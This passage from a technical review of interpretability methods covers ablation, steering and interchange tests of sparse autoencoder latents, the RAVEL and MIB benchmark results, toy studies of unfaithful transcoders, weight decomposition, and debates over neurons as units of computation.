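To change latent $j$, a researcher runs the network up to the SAE's layer, replaces the latent's value $z_j$ with a new value $z_j'$, and lets the network continue from

$$x' = x + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's direction. This edit leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation. Alternatively, the researcher can pass on the decoder's output after the edit, which discards the error.

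Editing a latent can give misleading results whether the reconstruction error is discarded or kept. Discarding the error changes the network's output even if nobody edits a latent, so the edited run should be compared with a run on the unedited reconstruction rather than with the original network. If the error is kept, it may still carry part of the feature. Suppose a true feature has strength 10, the latent captures 7 of it, and a later step responds the same way to any strength above 2. Setting the latent to zero leaves 3, so the output does not change and the network seems not to use the feature. A researcher can check for this by also removing the latent's direction from the error.

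### Ablation

Ablation sets a latent to zero, or to its average value, on inputs where it fires. If a latent stands for "this text is in French" and the network uses that information, ablating the latent on French text should make French words less likely to come next. It should have little effect on unrelated predictions, such as whether the next word is a noun. The effect needs to be compared with that of ablating other latents that fire about as strongly on the same token, because removing any large part of an activation harms the network's predictions somewhat.

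Zero may be a value the feature never takes in that context. Setting the French feature to zero while every other sign of French is present creates a combination that no real text produces, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally operates.

Ablation can also miss a variable that the network uses when something else makes up for its loss. If two components each provide enough evidence for an answer, removing either one alone does not change the answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that measuring the exact effect of each connection separately did not always find the best set of connections for a task. One likely reason is that single effects do not predict what happens when several connections are removed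 together. Ablating groups of related latents is therefore a useful second test when one latent seems to have no effect.

### Steering

Steering raises a latent on inputs where the feature is absent. If the network uses the feature, the output should change as it does when the feature is present, and the effect should grow with the latent's value over the range that occurs in real text. Steering with a random direction of the same length is the natural control. AxBench's steering scores do not show whether the network normally uses the steered direction.

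*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows how weak the evidence from steering can be. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths (one task is writing with negative sentiment). Hewitt also found two directions that steer towards separate tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. A researcher who tested any of these directions alone at one strength would have given it a label that fails at other strengths, in the first case, or when the two directions are added, in the second.

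One objection is that these directions are artificial, because Hewitt searched for them, whereas an SAE learns its directions from real activations. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes them, and that averages of activations are odd too. The experiment does not show how often SAE latents behave like this, and Hewitt accepts that a network may use some directions linearly. The experiment is still a good reason to test a latent at several strengths and in combination with others.

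### Swapping values between inputs

A swap, or interchange intervention, takes the new value from a second input. For example, a researcher runs the network on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the values of the latents that supposedly encode the continent, then substitutes those values while running the network on "Paris is in the continent of". If the latents encode the continent, the network should answer "Asia". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

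An advantage of swapped values is that real inputs produced them, but the resulting combination may still be new to the network. For example, no ordinary text describes Paris as a French-speaking city in Asia.

Swapping also tests a precise hypothesis. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task, calculates what it would output after the swap, and counts how often the network gives the same answer. But more than one causal model can pass. In the shop example, swapping in another order's number of books changes the delivery charge as predicted, even though the next layer uses only the total number of items. Detecting this requires swaps that keep the total the same and so should have no effect, such as replacing three books and one lamp with one book and three lamps. Tests of a latent therefore need to check that it doesn't affect outputs it shouldn't, as well as that it has the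 predicted effects.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned the Paris example into a benchmark covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each. A method must find a part of the activation that controls one attribute. Its *cause* score is the share of swaps that change this attribute to the second input's value, and its *isolation* score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues kept mainly questions that the network, Llama2-7B, could already answer.

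The comparison includes SAE latents and several alternatives. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a small set of directions by gradient descent, using the swaps as training examples. A multi-task version also learns to keep the other attributes unchanged. Another method learns a mask that selects entries of the raw activation. The table shows results for entities and for prompts that did not occur in training.

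| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Masked raw entries | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE did slightly worse than an edit with no effect, which would score about 50%.

The comparison disadvantaged the SAE in several ways. DAS and the masks were trained on swaps, while a classifier chose the SAE's latents for how well they predicted the attribute, not for whether they had the right effects. The SAE was also an early ReLU type with 16,384 latents. The edit discarded the SAE's reconstruction error, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge makes the method less faithful to the network. Newer SAEs do better in SAEBench's version of the test, but Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAE did as well on that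 version as the trained one.

Some low scores may also accurately reflect how the network stores attributes. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though language and continent were separable. If a network stores two attributes together, a faithful decomposition should not score 100%. Separation also depended on depth. For the country attribute, the isolation score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so testing only at an early layer could lead researchers to reject a method that works at later layers.

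### SAE latents against raw entries in MIB

MIB swaps the values of a task's intermediate steps between inputs. In two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the network carries a one. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, and 30 + 47 does not, so replacing the carry variable in the first sum with that from the second should make the network output 32 instead of 42. In multiple-choice science questions, the hypothesis is that the network finds the position of the right answer, then looks up its letter.

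Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with masks over three sets of units, which were raw entries of the activation, principal components, and latents from public SAEs. They trained all the masks to maximise success on the swaps, so the SAE latents had the same supervision as the other two sets, which they had lacked in RAVEL. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

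| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Raw entries | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

On the science questions, SAE latents were 9–14 percentage points worse than raw entries, including for a second variable, the answer letter. On the carry variable, SAE latents matched raw entries in Gemma and were worse in Llama.

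This is stronger evidence against SAEs than a poor probing score, because the test concerns variables that affect the network's answers. But it doesn't show that single raw entries are meaningful, because a mask can select many entries that carry a variable only in combination. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, a word they use for any entry of any activation, including the residual stream. Information that the SAE fails to reconstruct also can't be accessed through its latents, which may explain part of the gap.

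The carry results are harder to interpret because a failed swap could mean that the feature is wrong, that the causal model is wrong, or both. No method did well in Gemma, perhaps because none found the carry variable or because Gemma does not add by carrying.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark did better by learning nonlinear maps from activations to variables. A higher score from a more flexible map needs some caution, for the same reason as a good fit from a flexible factor model. A flexible enough map might make the swaps work for a variable that the network does not have. This worry applies less strongly to DAS, which searches only for linear directions. Testing on new inputs reduces the risk. A further control would be to search for a variable that the network has no reason to compute and see how well the method scores.

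### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so benchmarks on language models cannot compare a latent's causal role with its match to a true feature. Bal, an independent researcher, made this comparison in July 2026 on a small artificial network. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstructs them, with each feature absent 95% of the time. After training, it represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and measured recovery using a cutoff of 0.90 on absolute cosine similarity.

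| Latents allowed per input (TopK) | Squared error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

Recovery rose from 0.11 to 1.00 as the error grew about 34-fold. SAEs with an L1 penalty showed the same pattern, with recovery rising from 0.15 to 0.77. This is likely because only about one of the 22 features is present at a time (22 × 0.05 = 1.1), while an SAE that can use 13 latents in an eight-dimensional space can reconstruct almost anything from almost any directions. The table mixes different values of L0, so it is not evidence against comparing errors at the same L0. At an L0 of about 4, the TopK SAE had both a lower error and better recovery than the L1 SAE.

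Bal presented each feature alone, set its matching latent to zero, and divided the fall in that feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. The median ratio was about 169 in the good SAE, which used four latents at a time. It was zero in the poor SAE, which used 13 at a time, because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 samples of their feature. Two of the 22 never fired in the good SAE either, although their directions matched those of their features almost perfectly.

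The 17 inert latents are less surprising than the paper's abstract makes them sound. It describes them as 77% of recovered features, but they are 77% of all the closest matches, including those below the similarity cutoff for recovery. With a recovery of 0.11, only two or three features in the poor SAE would have passed that cutoff, and Bal names only one inert latent that did, with a similarity of 0.92.

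Bal then repeated the experiment with settings that make every run identical. The good SAE again recovered 22 features, two of which had inert latents. The poor SAE now recovered 18 features, three of which had inert latents. Bal considers the finding confirmed because inert latents appeared again. But recovery with 13 latents rose from 0.11 to 0.82, so the first row of the table may depend heavily on details of training.

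### Latents that steer but do not register the feature

Two latents in the good SAE were inert because the network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the SAE learned one latent for the line they share. That latent fired on every sample of feature 1. It never fired for feature 8 because its value would have been negative, and the encoder sets negative values to zero.

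This latent is already at zero on inputs with feature 8, so ablating it there has no effect. But forcing it to a negative value raises the network's output for feature 8, and this change is 310 times as large as the change in the other outputs. The latent therefore can't be used to detect feature 8, but it gives excellent control when used for steering. The other inert latent in the good SAE had the same cause, as did three in the second version of the poor one.

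The network uses the direction, but changing feature 8 does not change the latent, so in Borsboom's terms the latent does not measure the feature. Steering tests only whether the network uses the direction. Researchers who want to monitor a feature also need to show the network inputs that contain it and check that the latent fires, which takes much less work than an intervention.

The measure of recovery is as much at fault as the SAE. It ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so it counted a latent that points exactly away from feature 8 as a match.

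Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2-small, with 83 concepts and eight prompts for and against each. The true features aren't known for this model, so Bal used the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts as the concept's direction and lowered the cutoff for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven latents never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matching latents that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. Among the seven, the median ablation affected the target concept's words only 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may reflect the rough concept directions more than the SAE.

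This is one author's small study of a single artificial network, with few training runs, and it tests features only in isolation. It shows that a direction can match a feature's almost perfectly yet play no causal role in how the network registers that feature, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so researchers use it to describe what the layer does as well as what it represents. They can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how one latent affects the next. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, shows how such a replacement can match the layer's outputs while computing them differently.

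The original layer calculates the absolute value of each entry of its input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so one of the two terms handles positive entries and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one input in the data, the point $p$ with 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. The latents for the three separate entries shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$.

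The new latent improves the usual scores because it handles $p$ with one active latent instead of three. But the original layer does not treat $p$ as special, as a small change to the input shows. Suppose the latent's value is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 at $p$. If the third entry falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer changes only its third output, but the latent also falls to 0.9 and lowers all three reconstructed outputs.

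These memorising latents appeared only when the data repeated a point and training rewarded sparsity, and they became stronger as the product of the repetition and the sparsity reward increased. More pressure for sparsity can therefore make a replacement less faithful even when its outputs on the training data remain accurate.

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in their input. A layer's Jacobian lists how much each output changes per unit change in each input. Penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's removed the memorising latent in the toy model, although some of the other latents remained slightly wrong. However, Olah points out that a transcoder can match the Jacobian with latents that have large weights but barely fire, and that if the layer is in superposition, some of its Jacobian is interference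 that one would not want to copy.

Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary. A real network may also memorise repeated text, in which case a latent for that text is correct. The example shows that the fault can occur even when outputs on familiar data are accurate.

A later post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, found a related fault in transcoders whose latents can write to several layers at once. The post examines a hand-built two-layer network. The first layer works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced every output without using any latents in the second layer. Its eight active latents amounted to a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer. Training favours this because letting an already active latent write to another layer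 barely reduces sparsity.

In the original network, cutting the link between the two layers destroys the answer, which shows that the lookup table is wrong about the mechanism. A commenter objected that the skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and the training data had included all 16 possible inputs. The reply was that a transcoder is meant to show how the network reached the answer, and two mechanisms can give the same output for every input. The paper's evidence from language models is indirect. In Gemma-2-2B, such transcoders attributed nearly all of the output to the first two layers, while transcoders limited to one layer spread it about evenly across the layers.

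### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction that part $c$ reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. Suppose the flat rate in the shop's network is 5. The weights that turn books and lamps into a charge are then (5, 5). They form a single part that reads the direction (1, 1), which is the total number of items. Training an SAE on the activations could not reveal that the charge depends only on this total, but the weights show it directly.

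In larger matrices, the directions can again be rotated without changing the matrix. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the directions, then $UV^\top = (UR)(VR)^\top$ for any rotation $R$, so the weights alone do not determine the parts. Parameter decomposition therefore also favors sets of parts where only a few are needed on any input, and checks that removing the rest leaves the output almost unchanged. This makes ablation part of the training objective, so capturing a direction that varies in the data but has no effect on the output does not improve the objective.

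Parameter decomposition still favors using few parts, so it could merge two steps that often occur together, as an SAE does. Its test of which parts can be removed also covers only the inputs and combinations of parts tried in training. Parameter decomposition has the better target, but it needs the same checks against known networks and repeat runs.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes an early result in which VPD, a method published by the interpretability company Goodfire, found fewer active parts in a language model's feedforward layers than those layers have neurons. If each part is a true unit of computation, the layers have enough neurons to work without superposition, in which extra units are packed into shared neurons. But the count would also be low if VPD had missed or merged some parts.

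### The case for neurons

The network's computation may determine axes that its activations alone do not. A feedforward layer takes weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinear function to each sum separately to produce one neuron's output, and writes these outputs back to the residual stream. Because the function acts on one neuron at a time, rotating the axes changes the computation.

If two neurons' sums are 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates 0 and 1.41. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and turning back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Rotated axes reconstruct activations equally well, just as rotated factors fit test scores equally well, but applying ReLU gives the network's output only along the neurons' own axes. A sparsity score might select the same axes, but because of patterns in the data.

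This argument shows that neurons are real units of the computation, but not that people can understand them. Cammarata argues that people mostly can. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found what became the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable originally, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

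Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to neurons developing gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its triggers look unrelated to someone who sees only the end of training.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap judged a neuron by what it adds to the output, not just by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of a Gospel. A description based on its firing did not mention John. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

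In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each run. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also switched off single neurons and replaced them with simulations based on written descriptions. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is a stronger test of a description than using it to predict when a neuron fires, because it measures whether the description captures what the model depends on.

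In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Objections to neurons as the units

The 92.2% figure comes from one model and excludes a part of each layer that is always on. When inneratom-ai included that part, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. This model also sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. In two other models of this type, sorting the tokens by a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted.

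A small rise in average error has the same weakness as explained variance, because weak outputs that matter on one token in 10,000 could disappear without much effect on the average. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern about which prompts researchers test. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in those situations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

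The argument from the nonlinearity also does not extend to the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors expects superposition there but not in feedforward neurons, partly because the residual stream has more to store and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. MIB's good results for raw entries do not support neurons either, since most of those entries came from the residual stream.

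Even in a feedforward layer, the neurons may not be the variables that later steps use. In Apollo Research's example, ten neurons jointly approximate a square, so a list of neurons would describe how the network computes the square but omit the square itself. Researchers can test for this variable by swapping the neurons' weighted sum between two inputs. If that changes the output as predicted, and swapping the other nine directions changes nothing, the sum is the variable that the next step uses.
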